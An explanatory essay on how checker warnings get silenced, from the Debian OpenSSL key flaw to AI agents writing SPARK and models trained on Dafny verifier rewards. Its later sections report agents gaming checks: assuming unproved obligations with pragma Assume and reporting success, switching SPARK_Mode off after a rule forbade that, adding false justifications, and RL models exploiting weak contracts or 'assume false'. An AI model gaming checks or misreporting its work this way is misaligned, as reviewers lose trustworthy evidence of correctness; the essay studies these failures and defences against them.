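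Large language models do not meet these conditions. *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau, 2025) reports that the MISRA committee holds AI-generated code to the same standard as code written by people, because AI-generated code lacks the deterministic guarantees of a model-based generator. It must therefore go through static analysis, peer review and unit tests. *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* (DEVOPSdigest, 2025), a product announcement, is slightly milder, describing use of the relaxed plan for AI-generated code as "not recommended". Both accounts come from Parasoft, which sells checking tools, though Rozenau also belongs to the MISRA working group.

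The policy prevents developers from using the relaxed plan to excuse violations in AI-written code. It does little about rewrites, because `(uint16_t) pulses` passes the same checker whether a person or a model wrote it. AI tools already make such rewrites easy to request. For example, Parasoft's extension for a popular code editor explains a violation and suggests replacement code that a developer can accept with one click. Rozenau writes that developers still need to review these suggestions. To review the cast, a developer must find out whether the count can exceed 65,535, which neither the warning nor the proposed fix shows.

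## Debian OpenSSL: a warning silenced and a key generator broken

From September 2006 to May 2008, computers running current versions of Debian, a widely used Linux operating system, generated cryptographic keys that an attacker could guess. Debian's maintainer for OpenSSL, an encryption library used by many programs, had removed two lines of code because a checking tool kept reporting them. One of the lines supplied the library's random-number generator with its random data.

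### Why the checker complained

OpenSSL derives its random numbers from a pool of collected data. Cox (2008) explains in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that the pool is the running state of a hash function, which scrambles its input so that every input bit can affect every output bit. Programs add unpredictable data to the pool, such as bytes from the operating system's own random source. Adding predictable data does no harm, because the hash preserves the unpredictability already there. OpenSSL's developers therefore also added some uninitialised memory, which the program has not yet written to. They did so in case its leftover contents were unpredictable, a practice Cox calls mostly "voodoo and wishful thinking".

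Reading uninitialised memory is usually a mistake. Valgrind, a tool that observes a program while it runs, follows uninitialised data through copies and calculations and reports when the program makes a decision that depends on it. Once such data had entered the pool, every random number depended on it, so the reports could appear far away in programs that merely used OpenSSL. A developer looking for real memory errors in one of those programs had to pick them out from many false alarms.

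Richard Kettlewell reported the problem on 19 April 2006, in Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006). Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package, traced the warnings to two places in one source file.

### Two identical lines

```c
/* In ssleay_rand_add: essential */
MD_Update(&m, buf, j);

/* In ssleay_rand_bytes: dispensable */
#ifndef PURIFY
MD_Update(&m, buf, j);
#endif
```

`MD_Update` mixes `j` bytes from `buf` into the hash. Hudson (2008) explains in *The actual change*, a message in Debian's bug log, that `buf` has a different role in each function. In `ssleay_rand_add`, it holds the data a caller is adding to the pool, and nearly all the randomness OpenSSL collected went through this line. In `ssleay_rand_bytes`, it is the space where the caller will receive random numbers. OpenSSL mixed in the old contents of that space, which were often uninitialised, before overwriting them. Developers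 using Purify, a commercial tool similar to Valgrind, could already remove the call in `ssleay_rand_bytes` by compiling OpenSSL with the `PURIFY` option.

The first line could also read uninitialised memory, though Cox considers this much rarer. One function asked the operating system for up to 100 random bytes, then added the whole 100-byte buffer to the pool even if fewer had arrived. If it got 32, the pool received 32 random bytes and 68 uninitialised ones. The function could have passed on only the 32, or cleared the buffer before filling it. Roeckx instead deleted the line in `ssleay_rand_add`, which discarded all 100 bytes.

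flak's *easier understanding of the Debian OpenSSL bug* corrects the popular story that Debian cleared the buffer *after* the random bytes had arrived. It also shows that clearing the memory at the right moment would have been a good repair.

According to a reader's comment on Financial Cryptography's *Case study in risk management* (2008), Kettlewell's report concerned only the second line, and Roeckx extended the change to the first line. Cox finds Roeckx's reasoning wrong but understandable. Several callers passed uninitialised data, so the fault seemed to lie in the code they shared.

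### Why only the process number varied

After the edit, `ssleay_rand_add` accepted random data but ignored it. It still raised OpenSSL's estimate of the pool's randomness, because that estimate relies on a figure the caller supplies. OpenSSL checks the estimate and does not produce random numbers if it is too low, but this check could now pass because the estimate included data that had never reached the pool.

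Other calls to `MD_Update` remained, but the only input that was at all unpredictable was the process number, which the operating system assigns to each running program. On Linux these numbers normally went from 1 to 32,767. Two computers of the same type that ran the key generator under the same process number could therefore produce the same key, and there were only 32,767 possible keys of a given type and size, or about 15 bits of unpredictability.

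The total across all computers was larger, because the result also depended on the processor's byte order and word size and on whether a certain file of saved random data existed (Roeckx, 2008, *bad debian openssl and -rand option*). Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, gives 294,912 keys per key size, or nine sets of 32,768. An attacker could generate them all in advance. Within two days of Debian's announcement, the Metasploit project, which develops tools for testing and attacking computer systems, had published sets of such keys. It also advised trying process numbers below 200 first for keys generated while a computer was starting up.

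Cox points out that the process number, meant as an extra precaution, helped to hide the flaw. Without it, the generator would have produced the same key every time, and somebody would probably have noticed before the stable release. But the numbers from any single run still looked random, and Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have exposed the problem.

Comparing keys from many computers could have exposed the flaw. If the process numbers used to generate the keys were evenly spread, a sample of 213 keys would have had about a 50% chance of containing a duplicate. But Linux assigns process numbers in sequence, so a developer who generated a few hundred keys in a row on one machine would probably have seen no repeats.

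People came across duplicates by accident. *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024) recounts that GitHub found users with identical keys before anyone there knew the cause. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes encountering the flaw almost a year before the announcement and not reporting it. Luciano Bello, who reported the flaw, needed many primes and kept getting some of the same ones, according to a chat log a reader posted under Cox's article.

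### From the edit to the advisory

Roeckx's change first appeared in a package from May 2006. The changelog says it was meant to stop Valgrind's error messages "in unrelated code" (Debian, 2006), and Kettlewell's report was closed on 14 May. Kinkhorst (2008), in *DSA 1571 vulnerability first introduced in 0.9.8c-1*, explains that the edit had been made to a separate copy of the file, which the compiler never used. For four months Debian listed the warnings as fixed although the compiled library had not changed. On 17 September 2006, Debian broke the generator by releasing a version with the file moved "to the right place" (Debian, 2006).

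On 7 May 2008 Roeckx restored the essential line. His changelog entry (Debian, 2008) reads "ssleay_rand_add() really needs to call MD_Update() for buf." Debian published its security advisory on 13 May. Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, criticises this order of events because anyone watching the public repository could have seen the fix and worked out the flaw five or six days before Debian warned users.

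Debian left the second line disabled, and it was still disabled in a package from December 2010. By then OpenSSL's code contained a comment explaining why checkers flag the line. Calling it "dispensable" is a slight simplification, though. In *Valgrind patch leftovers*, a later mailing-list exchange, a user demonstrated a program in which two child processes with the same process number received identical random bytes on Debian but not on two other Linux systems. Roeckx replied that a program has to supply fresh randomness itself after creating a child process. Relying on leftover memory contents would indeed be a poor way to ensure that the two processes receive different bytes.

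### Keys that outlived the fix

Updating OpenSSL did not repair the keys people had already made with it. In the advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) told users to replace every key that an affected version had generated, including keys for remote logins over SSH, for private networks and for the certificates that identify websites.

Keys for the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) were at risk even if a healthy computer had generated them. Each DSA signature requires a fresh secret number *k*. The signer publishes two values, *r* and *s*, where

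*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*.

Here *h* is a hash of the message, *x* is the private key and *q* is a public prime number. Anyone who knows *k* can rearrange this to get

*x* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *q*.

On an affected system, the broken generator produced *k*, so an attacker could try the possible values. A single signature could be enough to reveal the private key.

The weak keys also spread to computers that had never run Debian. A user could generate a key pair on a Debian laptop and copy the public key to a server running another system. An attacker could then log in to that server as the user by trying every possible weak key. Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, reports that Debian suspended logins with such keys on its own machines and reset all passwords, since someone might have captured the passwords from weakly encrypted connections.

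Administrators were slow to replace weak keys. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak certificates. About 30% of the servers vulnerable when the survey began, four days after the announcement, were still vulnerable almost six months later. Heninger cites a 2013 count of 31,111 SSH servers with weak keys, or 0.34% of those using the common RSA type. According to *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024), many email domains were still signing messages with keys from the broken generator in 2024.

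### The question Roeckx asked

On 1 May 2006, Roeckx asked about the code on openssl-dev, a public mailing list. He quoted both lines, suggested commenting them out, and wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has" on the generator. The only effect he could see was that the pool might receive less randomness.

Ulf Möller, writing from an OpenSSL address, answered about three hours later: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The next day another subscriber also supported leaving out the uninitialised memory, and reported compiling OpenSSL with the `PURIFY` option and then seeing no Valgrind warnings about it. That option removes only the dispensable line, so the result was evidence that the essential one could stay, but nobody in the exchange drew that conclusion.

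Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team blamed Debian. In *The perils of security tools* (Laurie, 2008), he gives the maxim "never fix a bug you don't understand" and argues that distributors should send their changes to a program's developers instead of patching their own copies. He writes that if Debian had done so, the team would have laughed and then explained what a terrible idea the change was. Edge agrees that OpenSSL would probably have rejected a formally submitted patch. But OpenSSL's website described openssl-dev as the place to discuss the library's development, and OpenSSL's documentation did not mention the address that Laurie said Roeckx should have used.

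The wording was ambiguous. Roeckx mentioned debugging and did not say that he would ship the change to every Debian user, so Möller may have thought he meant a temporary test build. Cox first took the exchange to be about the production version, but acknowledged the other reading when a commenter raised it. Roeckx also left out the names of the two functions, and the lines look interchangeable without them. Hudson missed the difference on his first reading, even though he already knew that the patch had caused a serious flaw.

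Cox describes the case as "a failure of process, not of intelligence", and the exchange supports him. Roeckx obtained something like the approval that a MISRA deviation requires, but apparently from people who had not looked at the code. A reviewer who knew the generator and saw a side-by-side comparison of the whole file would have been much more likely to notice the mistake.

### A hazard that was not there before

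In most of the earlier cases, such as the cast of the pulse count, silencing the checker left a hazard in place. But OpenSSL's generator produced unpredictable keys until Roeckx removed the code behind the warnings. The closest parallel is Sorald, the Java repair tool that cleared some violations by deleting the code that contained them.

This makes the error harder to catch by checking whether the reported problem is gone. The change did fix that problem, because uninitialised memory no longer entered the pool through either line. A reviewer also had to ask what else the deleted code did. Roeckx wanted to make a useful checker usable again, so this was not gaming.

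### The Linux kernel's uninitialized_var() macro

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had a standard way to silence a related warning. The GCC compiler warns when a program might read a variable before giving it a value, and it sometimes does so even though the program always sets the variable in time. Kernel programmers could then declare the variable like this:

```c
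int uninitialized_var(error);    /* becomes: int error = error; */
```

Assigning a variable to itself stops GCC's warning but gives the variable no useful value. If the warning was correct, the fault remains. The macro also hides any similar fault that a later change introduces.

One such fault was in overlayfs, a file system that container software often uses. A function that copies a file's extra attributes declared its result, `error`, with the macro. If the file had only attributes that the function skips, the function returned whatever was left in memory, which a caller could turn into an invalid pointer. Developers fixed this in 2020 by initializing `error` to 0. Unlike in the MISRA example, where zero meant an empty tank, zero was the right value here because copying nothing counts as success.

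Kees Cook, a kernel developer who works on security, removed the macro from the whole kernel that summer, as Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, had recommended. Cook argued that it "papers over real bugs", or could in future, and that it also suppresses unrelated warnings, such as those about unused variables. He advised programmers to give the variable an initial value or improve the compiler instead.

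The removal seems less strict given its timing. A few months earlier, Torvalds had turned off GCC's "maybe uninitialized" warning in ordinary kernel builds because it raised too many false alarms, which left many uses of the macro with no warning to silence. Removing the macro eliminated many individual exceptions that a reviewer could search for, but the warning was already off for every variable in those builds.

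## AI agents proving SPARK code

Roeckx and the Linux developers silenced warnings they believed to be false. AI agents have silenced GNATprove's messages about code they had tried and failed to prove, and in one project part of that code was wrong. An agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs, so it can write SPARK, run GNATprove, read the messages and revise the code until none remain.

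### Security software written in a loop with GNATprove

The most detailed account, *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), comes from the German company secunet. It describes how agents wrote encryption routines, network protocols and a chat client in SPARK. The project switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no difference in quality.

The agent started from a description or a published standard. It wrote tests, contracts, code and loop invariants, ran GNATprove and the tests, and fixed whatever failed. It loaded a *skill*, a file of instructions for writing provable SPARK and diagnosing failed proofs. A human supervisor set the direction, reviewed the results and watched for gaming of the checks, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps.

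GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations in the collection:

| Part | Lines of code | Obligations | What GNATprove proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Correct results for hash functions, AES and X25519; otherwise no run-time errors |
| IKEv2 (private networks) | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| TLS 1.3 and chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
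| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Correct parsing; otherwise no run-time errors |
| SSH (remote login) | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map | 1,800 | 5,039 | Correct results |

A person wrote the hash map and its contracts, so about a tenth of the proof obligations concern human-written code. For the protocols and the quantum-resistant encryption schemes, the proofs do not show that the code computes the right result. So the project also used known-answer tests, which compare outputs with values published alongside a standard, and connected the programs to independent ones such as OpenSSH.

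### A new evasion after a written rule

ML-KEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes, is a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret key. The agent could not prove some of the obligations in its first version of ML-KEM, so it assumed them with `pragma Assume` and reported success. A human reviewer found the assumptions.

Philipp then added a rule to the skill forbidding the agent to use `pragma Assume` to silence an obligation that fails because the code or its contracts are weak. The rule stopped the assumptions, but the agent began to mark code `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places instead. Philipp says human review caught the assumptions but does not say how the exclusions were found. The project had no automatic check for either, so presumably a person noticed the exclusions too.

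Philipp does not mention the agent using `pragma Annotate`, which would have shown up in the "Justified" column of GNATprove's summary, unlike the two methods it did use. The agent was not necessarily trying to hide anything, since both methods lead directly to a report without open checks, which was its goal.

Philipp rejected a ban on `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which would have been easy to automate, because the programs need code excluded from SPARK to open network connections and get random numbers from Linux. Whether an exclusion is misuse therefore depends on why the agent made it, and the project enforces the rule against misuse through the skill's text and human review. A reviewer can find every exclusion in seconds but then has to read the excluded code. Switching a body back `On`, as in the experiment described earlier, would replace some of that reading.

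Relying on review is awkward because the project saved money mainly by reducing human attention. ML-KEM, another scheme called FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for FrodoKEM alone, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. Philipp estimates from this single comparison that supervision costs 20 to 40 times less than doing the work by hand. Agents then produced the remaining quantum-resistant schemes and protocols, several of them in one "largely unattended run". Reviewers would have noticed an evasion in such a run only afterwards.

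Philipp did not count the assumptions or exclusions, and does not report whether they hid real faults or only difficult proofs. No human programmers worked on the same tasks under the same conditions. The account is good evidence that agents evade proof and that banning one method did not stop them, but it does not show how often they do it or whether they do it more often than people. A later section gives rates for agents working with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs.

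GNATprove's automatic provers could not prove some true obligations. One concerned the indexing of bytes in ML-KEM, and another the rearrangement of an 8-by-8 block of bits in AES. AdaCore's manual allows `pragma Assume` for such cases. Philipp instead gave the agent a second skill, for Isabelle/HOL, a program in which the user writes out a proof and a small trusted core checks every step. The agent wrote both proofs, and the finished collection does not rely on any assumed mathematical facts.

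### Two faults that passed every proof

Two other faults got through without any escape hatch. FrodoKEM encodes a message in a grid of 64 numbers. Its smallest version puts two bits of a 128-bit message into each number, while its largest needs four bits per number to fit a 256-bit message. The agent's routine always used two. It never overflowed or accessed memory outside an array, so GNATprove proved it free of run-time errors, and it passed the known-answer tests for the smallest version. The tests for the larger versions exposed the fault.

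In SSH, the two computers derive their encryption keys from values that they have exchanged. The standard requires

*key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)*,

where *K* is a shared secret, *H* is a hash of the exchange, *X* is a letter that identifies the key, and ‖ joins the pieces together. The agent swapped two of them:

*key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)*.

Both versions hash the same number of bytes, so proving the absence of run-time errors does not reveal the difference between them. The opening handshake with OpenSSH also succeeded, because it depends on *H* but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted message then failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated successfully, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

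Philipp presents the FrodoKEM fault as a correct proof of a wrong specification. "Missing specification" would be more accurate for both faults, since no contract stated what the encoder or the key derivation should produce. But asking the agent for such a contract might not have helped. If the agent misreads the order of the fields in the standard, it can write the same mistake into the contract, the code and the tests, and GNATprove will confirm that the code satisfies the contract.

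Philipp's remedy is for standards bodies to publish specifications that a verifier can read directly. Another is to separate writing the specification from proving the code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project in which a human-guided agent writes the specification, and other agents' proofs count only if they prove the approved version. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, also see specification as the new bottleneck now that proofs are becoming easier to produce.

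### OpenUxAS: justifying checks on faulty code

In the second project, the agent used `pragma Annotate`. OpenUxAS is a US Air Force research platform, written in C++, that lets several drones plan together. Tony Aiello, a product manager at AdaCore, asked an agent to translate one of the platform's services, which manages the drones' sensors, into SPARK. AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) reports that the agent quickly produced about a thousand lines that compiled and ran.

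Aiello then asked it to prove the absence of run-time errors. After a long and expensive attempt, the agent had proved very little and had "littered" the code with justifications for the failed checks. This is less clearly gaming than the ML-KEM case, because AdaCore does not report that the agent claimed success. The justifications were also easier to find, since GNATprove counts them separately.

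The checks had failed for several reasons. The agent had put five nested loops into one procedure, which gave the provers too much to process at once. It had also copied general number types from the C++ code. If two variables can hold any 32-bit integer, their sum can overflow, and provers can't rule this out without narrower ranges. Aiello had the agent derive these ranges from the requirements, the message format and the C++ code.

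Other checks were unprovable because the C++ code was wrong and the agent had copied its mistakes. The service calculates the sensor's footprint, the area of ground that the sensor can see. The original code did not properly handle a sensor that was not pointing at the ground, and could calculate a nearly infinite or even negative width. A simplified formula shows how this can happen. If a camera is at height *h* and the upper edge of its view points down at an angle *δ* below the horizontal, that edge meets the ground at a distance of

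*d = h / tan δ*.

From a height of 100 metres, an angle of 10 degrees gives 567 metres and an angle of 0.1 degrees gives 57 kilometres. If the edge points one degree *above* the horizontal, *δ* is −1 degree and the formula gives −5.7 kilometres. A justification for the failed check might look like this:

```ada
Far_Edge := Height / Tan (Angle);
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive,
                 "range check might fail", "sensor points at the ground");
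```

If Aiello had accepted it, GNATprove would have analysed all the code that follows as if `Far_Edge` were in range, with no open check to warn a reader. If the developers had then removed the run-time checks because of the apparent proof, the program could have planned a flight with a negative distance. With the checks left in, it would have raised an exception as soon as a drone tilted its camera too far. The justification itself would have been false, unlike on the glider, where the justified message was a false alarm and the fault lay elsewhere.

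The tests would not have caught the mistake either. They sent the same messages to both versions of the service and compared the answers, so a bug copied from the C++ counted as a pass. When the answers had differed earlier, the agent had usually changed the SPARK code to match the C++ version's quirks. After Aiello and the agent set sensible limits on the footprint, the corrected version failed some of these tests, and the two had to record these as expected failures.

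### An unproved axiom about sine

Even correct code sometimes needed a fact that GNATprove could not supply. GNATprove knows only that a sine lies between −1 and 1, which was too imprecise for part of the sensor code. Aiello and the agent added an axiom in the form of an imported procedure, whose contract GNATprove takes on trust. Such an axiom might look like this:

```ada
procedure Sine_Bound (X : Float)
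  with Ghost, Import, Global => null,
       Pre  => X in 0.1 .. 1.5,
       Post => Sin (X) in 0.09 .. 1.0;
```

`Ghost` means that the procedure exists only for the proof. After a call to `Sine_Bound`, GNATprove can use the fact that the sine is at least 0.09 to rule out division by zero when the code divides by the sine.

The argument for the project's own axiom was in a comment, which gave the sine at both ends of the range and stated that it only rises or only falls in between. The second claim is essential because the sine can peak inside a range. Between 0.5 and 3.0, for example, it is about 0.48 at one end and 0.14 at the other but reaches 1 in between, so an axiom based only on the ends would be false. AdaCore considered a formal proof excessive for a demonstration, but calls axioms "nearly as risky as assumptions".

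GNATprove proved neither this axiom nor the agent's justifications. But the axiom was one precise claim that a reader could check with a calculator and some school mathematics, and GNATprove verified the axiom's precondition at every call. The agent recorded the technique in its notes and later proposed a similar axiom, which Aiello judged correct. A reviewer who searches only for `Assume` and `Annotate` will find neither axiom.

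### Skill files and a simulated rover

Aiello turned the lessons from OpenUxAS into a skill for the agent. AdaCore reports that the agent, using the first draft of the skill, completed the proof of the sensor service by itself, but does not say whether the agent started from the faulty translation. AdaCore later published the skill.

The main file, AdaCore's *gnatprove*, warns agents that the tool can exit normally while checks remain unproved. It also requires them to record the exact command for every run, because options can limit GNATprove to a single subprogram or check, and a clean result then covers only that part. The file tells agents that everything is proved when no warnings or check messages remain. That test is too weak on its own, because a justification or an assumption also removes the check message.

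AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) describes a later trial with the skill, on the navigation software of a simulated rover. One part of the software estimates the rover's position, using wheel sensors and a gyroscope 25 times a second and a satellite fix twice a second. The agent took about four hours to prove, without help, that this part is free of run-time errors, despite its difficult floating-point arithmetic. It isolated the hard steps in about ten small lemmas.

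The agent had first asked to replace the narrow number types for the position with plain `Float`. Aiello objected that this only moved the problem to more extreme values. The agent used `Float` anyway and added preconditions requiring the estimate to be within sensible limits before each call. Aiello was annoyed but accepted the result, since the proof met the request. This was not gaming either, because anyone could read the preconditions and GNATprove would check them at every call from SPARK code.

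But Aiello and the agent now had to prove, for the code that calls the estimator, that the estimate always stays within those limits. They tried several approaches and failed. The final program tests the preconditions as it runs. If one fails, it raises an exception, switches off automatic navigation and returns to the earlier control program. Aiello and the agent used a similar test for two postconditions that they believed but could not prove. These tests stop the rover from relying on a condition that is false, which a `pragma Assume` would not do by default.

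In the calling code, the agent also clamped a gyroscope value that it was converting. AdaCore calls this clamp "indefensible". When Aiello challenged it, the agent removed it and restructured the conversion, and GNATprove then proved the code without it. As with the glider's latitude, the clamp left no pragma to search for, and an expert found it by reading the code.

### memcp: a clean proof with assumptions at its edges

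By August 2026 the results looked very different. memcp is a program that stores notes from an AI agent's past sessions for use in later ones. Aiello wrote it in Python, then led its translation into SPARK as a hobby project. AdaCore's *memcp* (2026) reports that an agent wrote all the SPARK code and that GNATprove proved it free of run-time errors, with no `pragma Assume` and no justified checks. The work took just over a week, much of it in the background.

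This progress over four months doesn't necessarily mean that the agents became more honest, since an agent that can prove its code has little reason to silence a check. The models had improved, and AdaCore calls their progress in writing SPARK "breathtaking". The skill was also new, Aiello had more experience of supervising agents, and the task was easier to prove, because memcp mostly handles text, whereas the drone service involved trigonometry. The Python original of memcp also worked well, so the agent had fewer faults to copy.

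AdaCore also has a commercial interest in the result. Its November 2026 post *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a product that "proves every line" of AI-written code. This interest makes the company's accounts of failure, such as the one about OpenUxAS, more convincing than its accounts of success. But the memcp code is public, so anyone can search it for assumptions and rerun the proof.

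Some of the successes also provide little evidence about evasion. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes how an agent took about an hour to repair a seven-year-old proof that no longer worked with current provers. Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, already knew the code was correct, so the agent had no real fault to hide.

Summaries of finished work need checking as well. AdaCore's *Migrating C to Ada SPARK with Agentic AI* (2026) describes translating parts of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. A status summary lists nine units as done with "0 unproved", including one called `buf_queue`, but the diagram above it marks what is apparently the same unit as "proof pending". According to the status file for another unit, the functions connecting it to C code are `SPARK_Mode` `Off` and not subject to proof, so "0 unproved" does not cover them.

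memcp had a subtler problem of this kind. It relies on a database and two other libraries written in C and Rust, and the agent had to declare their functions in SPARK. One of them, `Changes`, returns the number of database rows that the last operation modified. In simplified form, the agent's declaration allowed this:

```ada
function Changes (Db : Address) return int with Import;
...
Before := Changes (Db);
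Insert_Row (Db);
After := Changes (Db);
pragma Assert (Before = After);    --  provable, but can be false
```

SPARK normally assumes that a function returns the same result when given the same arguments. `Db` is only the address of the database and does not change when the program inserts a row, so GNATprove can conclude that `Before` and `After` are equal. The agent had introduced a false assumption by omission, so a count of `Assume` and `Annotate` pragmas would still be zero.

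GNATprove issued 148 warnings, many of them about calls that seemed to have no effect, but the agent ignored them. AdaCore writes that agents do this by default. Aiello worked with the agent to eliminate the warnings by declaring the database as external state that can change between calls, and AdaCore added the technique to its skill. Ignoring a warning is less serious than silencing a failed check, but an agent whose only goal is "no unproved checks" has no reason to deal with warnings.

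Even with correct declarations, GNATprove has to assume that the C functions meet their contracts. For example, the contract of the function that closes the database requires it to clear the program's reference to the database. Aiello reviewed the C code and ran the tests with contract checks turned on, so that a violation would stop the program.

Aiello found two faults only by running the SPARK and Python versions side by side. The SPARK version shortened headlines to 100 bytes instead of 100 characters, which was harmless. The other, serious fault affected how memcp finds related notes, which it does by having a language model turn each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A wrong setting in one of the libraries added padding to short texts before the model processed them. The two versions should have produced lists with a similarity of 1.0 for the same text, but for the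 shortest texts the similarity was only 0.31. Aiello writes that without the side-by-side run, the fault would have gone into use and made the program considerably worse.

Aiello also guarded against people evading the proof. Every proposed change to memcp has to pass it, and a full run takes about 23 minutes on GitHub's servers. Aiello expected that somebody would eventually get tired of waiting and make the proof optional, and so set up GNATprove to reuse earlier results. A run with nothing new to prove now takes less than a minute, and the whole proof is redone from scratch every night in case a stored result is wrong.

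## Models trained on a verifier's verdict

The agents in the SPARK projects were already trained models asked to get code past GNATprove. Developers can also use a verifier during training, by rewarding the model for every program the verifier accepts. Most published experiments of this kind use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny has contracts and loop invariants much like SPARK's, and it also has escape hatches. The statement `assume false` makes everything after it provable, and the attribute `{:verify false}` switches verification off for a piece of code.

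### How a verdict changes a model

The method is a form of reinforcement learning. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as a contract with an empty body to fill in.
2. It writes several attempts, often eight.
3. A program runs the verifier on each attempt and turns the result into a score, for example 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it does not.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that it produces more attempts like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones.

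In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, what counts is how an attempt compares with the others at the same task. An attempt with score *r* gets the weight

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose seven of eight attempts are honest but unfinished proofs that score 0, and the eighth contains `assume false` and scores 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the eighth attempt gets a weight of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. The update makes the model more likely to write `assume false` and less likely to write the unfinished proofs. If all eight score 0, none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the task.

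Philipp gave the secunet agents a written skill file but did not train the models behind them. When an agent assumed an obligation instead of proving it, the harm was limited to that program, and a reviewer could have the assumption removed. If training rewards an assumption, the model becomes more likely to write one in later tasks, including tasks that nobody reviews. This can happen without the model planning it, because the first assumption can appear by chance in one of the attempts and the updates then make assumptions common.

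Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such training makes a model worse while its reward rises. Let *p* be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The average reward is *p*, but the share of correct attempts is *p*(1 − *q*). If training raises *p* from 50% to 60% and *q* from 10% to 40%, the reward goes up while the share of correct attempts falls from 45% to 36%. In general, correctness falls whenever

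*p* × (growth rate of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (growth rate of *p*).

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect wrongly accepted attempts from the training record alone, because the record looks the same whether or not any accepted attempts are wrong. The proof assumes that the monitor knows nothing about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts, so it doesn't cover a person who reads the programs and recognises `assume false`. In their experiments, they checked some of the accepted answers independently and fed the results into training, which reduced the errors and increased the share of correct answers.

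### Weak contracts in Dafny tasks

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. Each task had an English description, a contract and an empty body. An attempt scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. To block obvious tricks, the scoring program also gave 0 to any attempt that changed the preconditions or postconditions, or that contained `assume false` or `{:verify false}`.

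On 265 problems kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at its best. Tan then read the model's answers to the five of these problems that the run had logged. One was called Cowbell Packing. In simplified form, the contract and the model's answer were:

```dafny
method PackCowbells(input: Input) returns (answer: int)
  requires Valid(input)
  ensures answer >= 0
{
  answer := 0;      // written by the model
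}
```

The contract requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that ignores its input earns the full reward, as it would under the SPARK contract of `Occurrences`.

In another task, Farm-area, the contract defined the right answer through a helper function that calculates `a * b - a - b + 1`. The model's whole program was a call to that helper. This is less serious, because the program computes the right area for every valid farm. But the task was meant to test whether the model could work out the calculation, and the model scored a success without having to do so. A task designer can mark such a helper for use only in the proof, like the `Ghost` procedure in the SPARK example, so that ordinary code cannot call it, although the model could still copy the formula.

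Tan also saw the answers converge on short, repeated templates, some of which compiled but did not verify. This is consistent with a reward function that gives 0.1 for compiling.

The thesis calls these patterns specification hacking. Neither program changed the contract or assumed anything, so Tan's filter had nothing to catch. The five problems show how the model earned rewards it should not have had, but they are too few to show how often this happened, and the thesis gives no rate for the other 260.

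Tan next had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the contract matched the description, and for how much of the solution the contract revealed. Training on the 1,149 tasks that passed was far less successful, with the average score on held-out tasks peaking at 0.247 and ending at 0.097. The filter had also removed easy tasks, so the drop does not measure how much of the earlier success was hacking. In a final experiment, a larger model could see the verifier's messages and try each task up to four times. It solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks. Tan warns against crediting the feedback alone for this result, since the model, the reward and the number of attempts also changed.

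Cleaner tasks gave the model less to learn from. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain any success, and in the other groups every attempt gets the same score. Rewarding partial progress gives the model more to learn from, but the 0.1 reward for compiling shows that a model can earn partial credit without getting any closer to a proof.

### Earlier filters against exploits

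Researchers had seen such exploits before anyone trained on Dafny's verdicts at this scale. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used a language model to translate Dafny programs into Verus, a verifier for Rust. The system added the translations that Verus accepted to a pool of examples, which it showed the model in later rounds. This had an effect similar to training, even though the model's parameters never changed, because whatever passed became more common.

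Three filters screened the pool. The first searched the text for `assume(false)`, markers that exclude code from verification, and trivial preconditions. The second used a model to compare each translation with the original. The last used a model to try to satisfy the new contract with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the model succeeded, the system discarded the translation. A filter like the last one would probably have rejected Cowbell Packing.

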